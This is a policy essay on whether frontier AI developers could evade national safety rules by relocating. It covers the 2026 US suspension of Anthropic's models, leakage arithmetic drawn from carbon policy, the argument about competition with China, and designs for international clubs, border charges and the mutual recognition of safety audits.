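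On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, along with staff and computing for joint research.

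So a government can halt a leading commercial model within hours, under existing law, even when the company disagrees with the decision. Anthropic's location made little difference, because the order applied to the model and to foreigners anywhere. A London office or a foreign subsidiary would not have helped. OpenAI complied without a public order, announcing on 26 June that it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (Kahn, 2026).

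The episode is weaker evidence about whether developers would relocate, because Anthropic wasn't trying to leave. It obeyed the order for 18 days and expected to get its models back. A developer facing a permanent refusal would have more reason to resist. The order also came after release, so if the weights had been published, it would have been too late to stop their spread.

The order's legal basis was shaky. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the Commerce Department relied on a power over emerging technologies and on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The order also contradicted the department's earlier advice on remote access, as does the later rule on rented chips. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the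 order. A safety regulator that used these powers could expect similar lawsuits.

The order resembled an affirmative requirement in that access stayed blocked until the government was satisfied. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and there was no published standard for what Anthropic had to prove. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair process set out in law. Unpredictable orders could give developers a reason to spread their business abroad, while a statute with clear criteria and deadlines might make them more likely to stay.

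### What developers threatened and what they did

Developers have warned about leaving several times, though seldom with any details of where they would go.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act | He said days later that OpenAI had no plans to leave; it announced a Dublin office that year and signed the Code of Practice in 2025 |
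| August 2024 | OpenAI wrote that California's SB 1047 could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill in September; OpenAI stayed |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed leaving California if it obstructed their restructuring | OpenAI denied having such plans; the restructuring went ahead in October |

Altman's remark about Europe was conditional, and legislators changed the AI Act before passing it, so OpenAI's decision to stay doesn't prove that he was bluffing. His warning may have helped soften the law.

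SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied to OpenAI that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. If so, a developer moving to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody knows whether any developer would have tried to avoid it this way.

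The 2025 discussions concerned OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Its leaders talked about leaving California if the state created regulatory obstacles to the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The property news site Bisnow reported that OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave". The company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco. The state's attorney general apparently took the possibility of a move seriously. He later announced that OpenAI had committed to remain in California in return for his not opposing the restructuring.

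No frontier developer seems to have left California over S.B. 53 since it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic supported the law and still gives a San Francisco address. xAI sued in December 2025 to challenge a different California law, on disclosing training data. These cases, like the signatures on the EU's Code of Practice, are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a costlier proof requirement.

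Some technology companies carry out threats to relocate. Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla out of California in 2020, during a dispute over pandemic closures, and the company moved its headquarters to Texas the following year. In 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, where its old headquarters had been. A California law would still have covered Tesla after the move if it applied to engineering work in the state and not only to companies headquartered there.

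### How the hold differs between regulators

The US federal government has by far the strongest hold, because it has power over the main cloud companies, the banks and much of the chip supply as well as the developers. Much of this power belongs to the president, who can choose not to use it. Congress could make a departure less rewarding without relying on him. US tax law already does something similar: if a company moves its legal home abroad but its old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of the new parent, the tax authorities generally treat the parent as American unless the group has substantial business in the new country. A safety law could include this clause:

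> A developer established in this country when it began to train a covered model remains subject to this Act for that model and any model substantially derived from it, wherever the developer later moves. A company that acquires most of such a developer's shares, research staff or model weights has the same duties for five years.

The regulator could enforce this only against people and assets within its reach, but a developer that moved would usually leave some behind.

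An American state cannot stop chips or money from crossing its borders, and a developer can move to another state without visas or export licences. California can instead rely on its concentration of researchers and its market, so it should attach duties to both local research and local sales.

Most frontier developers are already based outside the EU, so few could leave it. OpenAI and Anthropic would only have to decide whether to keep selling there. The EU has more reason to worry that Mistral would leave, because a cost that an American company could spread over a worldwide business would be a bigger burden for Mistral. But Mistral also wins customers who want a European supplier, and it would lose some of that appeal by moving to the US. EU countries have some power over the supply of chips, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Using that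 power to enforce a safety law would be drastic, and it would hurt chipmakers long before it affected a developer.

A small country usually has only a developer's office, a data centre or a modest number of customers. The leverage a data centre gives it changes over time. Before construction, the developer can withdraw with little loss, as OpenAI did when it paused Stargate UK. Once the chips are running, the host can threaten to switch them off, which Leicht thinks could help middle-sized countries enforce agreements with developers. That leverage fades as the chips become obsolete and the developer decides where to put their replacements. A small country that wants to use it should write the safety conditions into the building permit and the power contract, because a developer that discovers them later will probably put its next data centre elsewhere.

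## Working out whether acting alone raises or lowers total risk

Even if no developer relocates, a safety requirement in one country could leave the world less safe. The companies that obey it are probably the more careful ones. While they prepare safety cases, their customers, investors and some of their researchers can go to foreign rivals that skip the same tests. The world's most advanced model may then belong to a company that has never had to show its models are safe, and the regulator will know very little about that company.

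In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, United Nations University's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. Danny Tobey, who chairs the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which then swells elsewhere. The comparison assumes that all the risk the rule removes at home reappears abroad. Whether it does depends on how much activity moves and how dangerous it becomes there.

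### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI development in a country carries a total risk of 1 before the rule. The rule cuts the risk per unit of activity that stays to s. A share m of the activity moves abroad, where each unit carries risk k. Total risk is then

(1 − m)s + mk,

and the rule lowers total risk if this is less than 1, which means

m < (1 − s) / (k − s).

Nobody has measured s or k for AI, so the values in this table are only illustrations.

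| Risk left at home (s) | Limit on the share that moves, if k = 1.5 | Limit if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% |

If the rule halves the risk at home and activity that moves abroad becomes 50 per cent more dangerous, the rule lowers total risk as long as less than half of the activity moves. If the activity that moves becomes three times as dangerous, the limit is 20 per cent. A weak rule removes so little risk at home that even a small amount of movement can cancel the benefit. A stricter rule can still lower total risk when more activity moves, but it also gives developers more reason to leave.

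Critics can easily overestimate k by comparing a careless company abroad with a careful one at home. If the careless company was just as careless before it moved, its move adds nothing to total risk. If it moves to a country with a similar law, k may be below 1, and the rule would then lower total risk no matter how much activity moves.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the amount of AI development stays the same, but some projects would probably stop instead of moving. If 10 per cent of the activity stopped, the limit for s = 0.5 and k = 3 would rise from 20 to 22 per cent. The formula also leaves out the benefits of the cancelled projects, some of which might have produced medicines or better defences against cyberattacks.

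It also assumes that foreign rivals carry on as before. Suppose their total risk equals the home industry's before the rule, and the rule raises it by letting them take the lead. With s = 0.5, k = 1.5 and 10 per cent of activity moving, the rule cuts the combined risk from companies that stay and companies that leave by 40 per cent, so the rivals' risk would have to rise by more than 40 per cent for total risk to increase. This could happen if they cut corners on safety to get ahead, but they might also feel less pressure to hurry once the leader slows down.

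Safety methods can spread too. Home developers would have to create tests and monitoring tools for their safety cases, which foreign companies could copy. If the same rivals used them to cut their own risk by 10 per cent, the limit for s = 0.5 and k = 3 would rise from 20 to 24 per cent.

Adding risks together works well when they are small and independent. For example, two such risks of 1 in 1,000 combine to almost exactly 2 in 1,000. Adding works less well if a foreign developer would soon cause the same disaster anyway, in which case the domestic rule mainly delays the disaster.

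### How much leakage environmental rules have caused

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that dirty industries move to countries with lax rules. For climate policy, the usual measure is the carbon leakage rate, the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home.

This rate is not the same as m. In the example with s = 0.5 and k = 1.5, if 10 per cent of activity moves, risk falls by 0.55 at home and rises by 0.15 abroad, so the leakage rate is 27 per cent. A rule always breaks even at a leakage rate of 100 per cent. Anyone who compares a 27 per cent carbon leakage rate with the 20 per cent limit in the table, which is a limit on m, will wrongly conclude that the rule backfires.

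*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both economic models and observed effects. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025), an OECD paper, estimates leakage from trade data. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, also from the OECD, looks at cement and steel plants and calls its leakage figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

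| Source | Method | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies of emissions trading | −8% to 90%, mean 27% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Manufacturing trade, 49 countries, 2000–2020 | Median 3%, mean 14% |
| OECD paper on cement and steel | Plant emissions and trade data | About 13% |

All of these figures are below 100 per cent, so each implies that the policy still cut worldwide emissions. Hemmerlé and colleagues found much higher leakage in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals, which explains why their mean is so far above their median.

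The observed effects are mixed. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on international trade, or on emissions that companies shifted to their own subsidiaries. They did find a significant effect on investment, with regulated companies expanding in places outside the scheme. Some of the studies found that this expansion was more common in industries that are easy to move. It happened even in China's pilot schemes, where the average carbon price was only $5 a tonne.

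AI development probably resembles the investment cases more than the trade cases. A developer can choose where to rent its next cluster and move a model's weights for almost nothing, whereas cement is expensive to ship. The trade results also come mostly from years when the EU gave vulnerable industries free emission permits, so they partly reflect the effect of shielding the companies most likely to leave. A safety regulator could not shield those companies without giving up much of the benefit of regulation.

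Leakage can also occur when no company relocates. One study in the review estimated 42 per cent leakage when American power stations switched from coal to gas. According to the study, the total could exceed 100 per cent after counting higher American coal exports and extra gas production worldwide. Similarly, if a safety law led American developers to buy fewer AI chips, foreign developers could buy more, unless export controls prevented it.

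On the other hand, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at their unregulated sites. A developer might use the same security and testing everywhere because that is simpler than running two systems.

Modelled leakage falls as a policy covers more of the world. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10 per cent of global emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. This favours the United States because most leading developers are American, so a US requirement would cover much of the frontier even without allies. A small country that regulated only its own developers would cover almost none of it.

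A US requirement that also covered foreign affiliates and sellers would probably lower total risk, because developers would find it hard to relocate and leakage would have to be worse than in any of the pooled carbon models to cancel the benefit. The carbon evidence is inconclusive, though, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while one very dangerous AI model abroad could add more risk than is removed by making many models at home safer.

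### How governments and companies react to each other

Leakage also depends on how the government responds when companies try to avoid its law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game. The government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies may leave the market. The table lists the game's four possible outcomes, with a last column added to show how each affects the calculation above.

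| Outcome | When it is likely | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | The harms seem small, enforcement costs too much, or companies have captured the regulator | None; it stays at 1 |
| Compliance | Evasion costs more than compliance, or companies fear tougher rules later | Falls, because m is small and s is low |
| Partial evasion | The government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes | Falls less, because evaders stay risky and may take customers from companies that comply |
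| Withdrawal | Compliance costs more than the market is worth | Depends on k, since the company carries on elsewhere |

Lancieri and colleagues see withdrawal as protecting a country's citizens but leaving them without some technology. This is truer of privacy than of AI models that can do harm across borders.

When many countries set AI rules at once, the result could be separate but compatible national rules, international harmonisation, one powerful market setting the standard for everyone (as in the Brussels Effect), or a complete split into national AI systems. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing and data, and cooperate only where both sides gain. They think worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels Effect are unlikely in the short to medium term.

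The game has no numbers, so a legislature can't use it to predict which outcome its own law would produce. Identifying where companies would go does help, though. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's order of January 2025, which rescinded several of Biden's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to move to the United States. If the United States is the main refuge from stricter rules, an American requirement would close that refuge, while a European one would leave it open.

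### How a weak rule can lower safety at home

A rule can also backfire inside a single country. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model with a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add.

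In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: ½b₁ − b₀²

specialist: ½b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

where b₀ is the safety level after the developer's work and b₁ is the final level.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
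|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer stops investing because it knows the law will make the specialist invest. The final level of safety falls only slightly here, but it would fall by about a quarter if the minimum were just above 0.375. In the third row, both companies earn more than they would without a rule, because each benefits from the other's investment, which the law guarantees.

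This matters for any country that can't regulate a foreign developer and regulates local hospitals or software firms instead, as it might with open-weight models. But the effect occurs only when the minimum is below the safety level the companies would have reached on their own. If a country sets its requirement well above current practice, the rule will not backfire this way, although the specialist may give up on the product.

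*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model that includes competition. Rules on companies that adapt a developer's AI model can do harm when competition is severe, and very strict rules may make these companies stop using the AI model. Moderate auditing of the developer always helps if these companies also invest in safety.

Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a medical chatbot, but less so for protection against a pandemic, since most of the people it protects are not customers. Their model also has only one country, so it can't show whether the developer would leave.

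### The argument about losing to China

Many American politicians and companies worry more about China overtaking the United States than about developers leaving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives several examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, though he now wants limits on the speed of AI development.

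The worry is reasonable, because a hostile government with the best models could use them for espionage and cyberattacks, and a safety case in California would not stop this. That government might also deploy systems that nobody could control.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the case for dropping safety rules depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the lead will last, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

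On the first, Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. In a popular user ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Gaps on standard tests almost disappeared, though partly because both countries' models scored close to full marks. The 2026 estimates of four to eight months described earlier suggest that a real but short lead remains.

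A short lead is also easier to lose. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and each generation of models takes a year. If a safety review adds three months to every generation, the lead is gone after two generations. If developers can work on the next model while the regulator reviews the last one, the three-month delay happens only once, and they keep half their lead. A legislature worried about China should let developers file early so that reviews overlap with development.

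On the second point, Abiri relies mostly on other industries. Financial start-ups that took part in a British regulator's testing scheme raised more money, but the regulator chose which firms to admit, so they may already have been better firms. Drug approval is a closer comparison, because a manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and later passed further reforms. This shows that money and clear procedures can make such reviews much faster. But 9.9 months is longer than America's lead in AI, and it doesn't include the years of trials beforehand.

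Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can cause serious delay. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. An affirmative safety requirement would also be more burdensome than most of the AI rules he discusses, so his evidence provides only limited support for such a requirement.

His third point is the strongest. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. If American developers are six months ahead and spend all six months building the next model, they face the same dangers as their rivals, only sooner. A safety requirement is one way to make them spend part of the lead on testing and security. The requirement makes less sense once the lead is gone, because a delay would then put a rival ahead.

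### How strict China's rules are

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, although the argument that regulation would hand China the lead often assumes that Chinese developers face none. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may need to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to Abiri, the search company Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment.

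The process later became faster. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Beijing had also softened the draft before adopting it, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic duty to ensure that all generated content was true. Abiri calls the rules heavy-handed in one place and deliberately flexible in another. Both descriptions are fair, because China is strict about content but tries not to slow its companies down.

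China has also required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, but it doesn't require developers to prove that a model is safe.

China's approval process is closer to an affirmative requirement than anything in the American state laws, since a company may have to satisfy officials before launching a service. But the officials look mainly at political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, not at whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without a security assessment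 under those rules.

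## Designing clubs and border measures against arbitrage

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer can try to persuade the developer's own government to do so. Persuasion often fails, because every country benefits from other countries' safety rules whether or not it has any itself. Suppose a safety requirement would cost one country $10 billion a year and prevent $25 billion a year of expected harm, spread around the world in proportion to the size of each country's economy. A country with a fifth of the world economy would pay $10 billion to spare itself $5 billion of harm. It would rather leave regulation to others, although the world would be $15 billion better off if it acted.

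Economists call this free riding. A club tries to fix it by putting outsiders at a disadvantage until they adopt the members' standard. In this example, staying out would have to cost the country more than $5 billion a year.

### Why voluntary agreements stay weak

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out the theory for carbon emissions. In his simplest model, a country acting alone chooses the carbon price

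τ = θ × γ,

where θ is its share of world output and γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output sets a price of $2.50. The average across all countries comes to about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

A voluntary agreement raises the price only a little. Two countries both gain if each takes into account the damage it does to the other. But every new member pushes the agreed price further above what any member would choose alone, which makes leaving more tempting. If all countries are alike, only groups of two or three are stable.

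Nordhaus's remedy is a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions, each of which joins only if it benefits from doing so. None joined without a tariff, but with a target price of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation. His example of the US decision, which assumes that the other rich countries have joined, shows how the tariff changes the choice.

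| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from the tariffs that the US would levy on the remaining outsiders, and Nordhaus assumes that nobody retaliates. If retaliation wiped out the US trade gain of $36.7 billion, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, but heavier retaliation could make staying out the better choice.

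Strict targets worked badly. With a target of $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one, because so many regions accepted the penalty and stayed out. For the same reason, Bourany (2024) treats membership, the carbon tax and the tariff as a single choice in a follow-up model. An affirmative safety requirement is among the strictest demands an AI club could make, so the founders might do better to start with security rules and testing before release, and add the full burden of proof once the club is large.

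Countries can also negotiate over one number for carbon. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on risk, but two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the model meets the limit.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that adopt them in their own law and show they can enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies.

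Members would then put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. In the stronger version, a country has to write both bans into its own law before it can be certified. Harack (2024) points out in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that governments would then have to cooperate to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, whereas they normally have to cooperate to punish one.

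Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' authorities supervise their airlines to international standards, and can ban a country's airlines from the US if its authority doesn't. Trager, Harack and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their goals.

The import ban would be hard to apply as written. A customs officer can tell that an aircraft comes from an uncertified country, but not that an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. A narrower ban on AI services and products that run a model would be much easier to enforce.

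### How large a charge would have to be

A club could also let uncertified AI in but charge for it. Climate economists call such a charge a border adjustment, because it offsets the advantage of producing under laxer rules. Suppose Larkfield has moved to an uncertified country and has annual revenue of $20 billion. Compliance would cost it 2 per cent of that, or $400 million, and 60 per cent of its sales, or $12 billion, are inside the club. The charge removes the gain from staying out if

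t > c / w,

where t is the rate of the charge, c is the cost of compliance as a share of revenue, and w is the share of sales inside the club. Here that is 0.02 / 0.6, or about 3.3 per cent. The rate has to be higher than 2 per cent because Larkfield pays nothing on its sales elsewhere.

| Share of sales inside the club | Charge needed if compliance costs 2% of revenue | If it costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
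| 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 11% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth for an affirmative requirement, because of the cost of delay. In that case, a small club would need a charge high enough to amount to a ban. A larger club needs a lower charge, so each new member makes the next one easier to recruit.

The formula assumes that Larkfield bears the whole charge. If Larkfield can pass part of it on to customers inside the club by raising prices, the rate has to be higher. Larkfield's new host could also refund the charge. At $400 million a year, that would be a modest subsidy for a rich government that wanted a frontier developer.

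A more basic problem is that a charge may not prevent a catastrophe. Larkfield could pay its $400 million every year and keep selling a model that nobody has shown to be safe. A ban would keep the model out of the club's markets and cost Larkfield its profit on $12 billion of sales. Charges make more sense for lesser breaches, such as late reports, or for a transition period before a ban.

### Models that cost nothing

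If Larkfield gives its weights away, the 3.3 per cent charge comes to zero. The club could charge the companies that host the model instead. But if they earned $1 billion a year from it, they would owe only $33 million, and Larkfield would still owe nothing.

The club therefore has to rely on other measures. All members can forbid hosts and product makers from using an uncertified model. This works better than one country's ban, because a customer can't get around it by renting a server in another member state. It still doesn't affect people who run the model on their own machines.

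Members can also withhold the chips that Larkfield needs for its next model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the most advanced AI chips to participating states. He calls it an "NPT for AI", after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reinforced the international inspection agency that countries had set up a decade earlier. The agreement could start with few members, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain for these chips. It would not affect weights that Larkfield has already published, and withholding chips will be less effective as Chinese chips improve.

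Nordhaus's uniform tariff would still apply in this case, because it falls on everything the host country exports, whatever Larkfield charges. It would also apply if Larkfield kept its model for internal use. But it would penalize oil workers and clothing factories for their government's AI policy, and Nordhaus thinks countries should not use the mechanism for every worthy cause.

### Ozone, money laundering and carbon

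The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances.

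Trade rules were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China and India joined only after the fund was created.

The protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. A ban on goods designed with an uncertified AI model would run into the same difficulty.

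The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. Banks then check transactions with those countries more carefully, which makes business there slower and more expensive. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

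The United Arab Emirates, now one of the likelier places for an AI developer to relocate, went on FATF's grey list in March 2022, tightened its controls, and came off in February 2024. But FATF's reviews have found that countries are better at passing the required laws than at applying them. Powerful members also seem to get gentler treatment. In 2016 FATF's assessors found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying companies' real owners, yet it has never been on the grey list.

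The EU's carbon border charge most closely matches the arithmetic above. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods must buy certificates to cover the emissions from making them, at the EU's carbon price minus any carbon price already paid abroad. An importer that can't document the emissions has to use a default figure with a mark-up, so missing evidence counts against it. A safety regulator could treat missing training records the same way.

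It is too early to know how well this works. The charge covers imports from 1 January 2026 onward, but the certificates that importers use to pay it don't go on sale until February 2027. The charge is one reason Turkey passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025 and Britain plans a similar border charge for 2027, though both had other reasons too. Russia has filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and India has objected strongly. Nordhaus found that charges of this kind do little to bring countries into a club, because most emissions come from producing things that aren't exported. Border measures on AI would likewise do little about dangerous models that developers use only internally.

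### Chips in exchange for safety laws

One American bill would restrict chip exports to push other countries towards safety laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes certain protections. Section 4 would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The ban would include re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would cover some chips that have already left the United States.

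The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill's export ban is meant to stop a global race. Existing chip controls depend mainly on a country's relations with Washington, but under this bill any country could qualify for exports by changing its laws.

The bill has serious weaknesses as a club rule, though. A country must match laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, which resembles an affirmative safety requirement, but also laws on sharing AI's profits with the public, local vetoes over data centres, and union jobs for the people who build them. A country with an excellent safety regulator could fail to qualify because it subsidises electricity. The bill doesn't explain how the Commerce Department should decide what is comparable, and it has no procedure for applying.

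The export ban would also start on the day of enactment, when the United States would not yet have the required laws. Other countries would reasonably ask why they had to go first. Probably none would qualify at the start, so the ban would amount to a worldwide embargo with no quick way to earn an exemption. A better version would list only the safety conditions, give countries a year or two to meet them, and apply them to American developers on the same date.

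Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. In August both versions were still in committee, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

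### Accepting another country's audits

Members of a club also need a way to accept each other's assessments, or a developer would have to prove the same thing to each of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, reserves one of its top grades for those with arrangements for mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. No two governments seem to have agreed yet to accept each other's audits of frontier models.

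Medicines show how long mutual recognition can take. In 1998, the United States and the EU first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. The arrangement didn't cover every EU country until 2019, after American officials had assessed each national inspectorate. Each side's own regulators also kept the power to decide whether to approve a medicine.

AI regulators could divide the work in the same way. An audit that finds that Larkfield's servers are secure, or that a model failed a certain test, is just as useful in another country. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political judgement, and a country might accept the findings but not the conclusion. A clause could read:

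> The regulator may rely on an audit or test that another country's regulator has supervised if that country requires developers to prove a covered model is safe before they train or release it, lets this country's inspectors attend, and shares the full report. Recognition lasts three years. The regulator must publish its reasons for granting or refusing recognition, and may reject a model even if a foreign regulator has approved it.

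The last sentence keeps developers from shopping for a lenient regulator, as crypto firms could in the EU.

### What talks between governments have produced

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not started talks on a shared safety requirement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

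Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing them could eventually help the two countries recognise each other's tests. The main result officials announced afterwards concerned weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement included this. He also said that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

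As of early December, neither government seems to have published a common test or any rules for the incident channel. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include an organisation that certifies American law.

Company leaders have called for coordinated pacing, usually on condition that others slow down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei said something similar in February. These offers fit Nordhaus's model well, since each leader would accept a burden if others shared it. They have not led to any agreement between governments. Amodei's later proposal for legislation could give companies some assurance that competitors in their own country would slow down, but an international agreement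 would also need a way to check that foreign developers had done so.

### Trade law and retaliation

A club that penalises imports will probably face a legal challenge. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff would conflict with existing trade treaties and wants countries to amend them. An AI club might not need such amendments. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness", and the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule in 2001. A safety law should therefore judge foreign laws by their results and apply the same standard to domestic developers.

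Charges raise a separate problem when developers deliver models over the internet. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to levy customs duties on electronic transmissions and have renewed that promise repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for up to two more years. Some regional trade agreements contain a permanent ban on such duties. A club could instead charge a regulatory fee on every uncertified model, domestic or foreign, though an opponent would call that a customs duty under another name. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a club might suffer little from losing a case, but its members would also have little protection against illegal retaliation.

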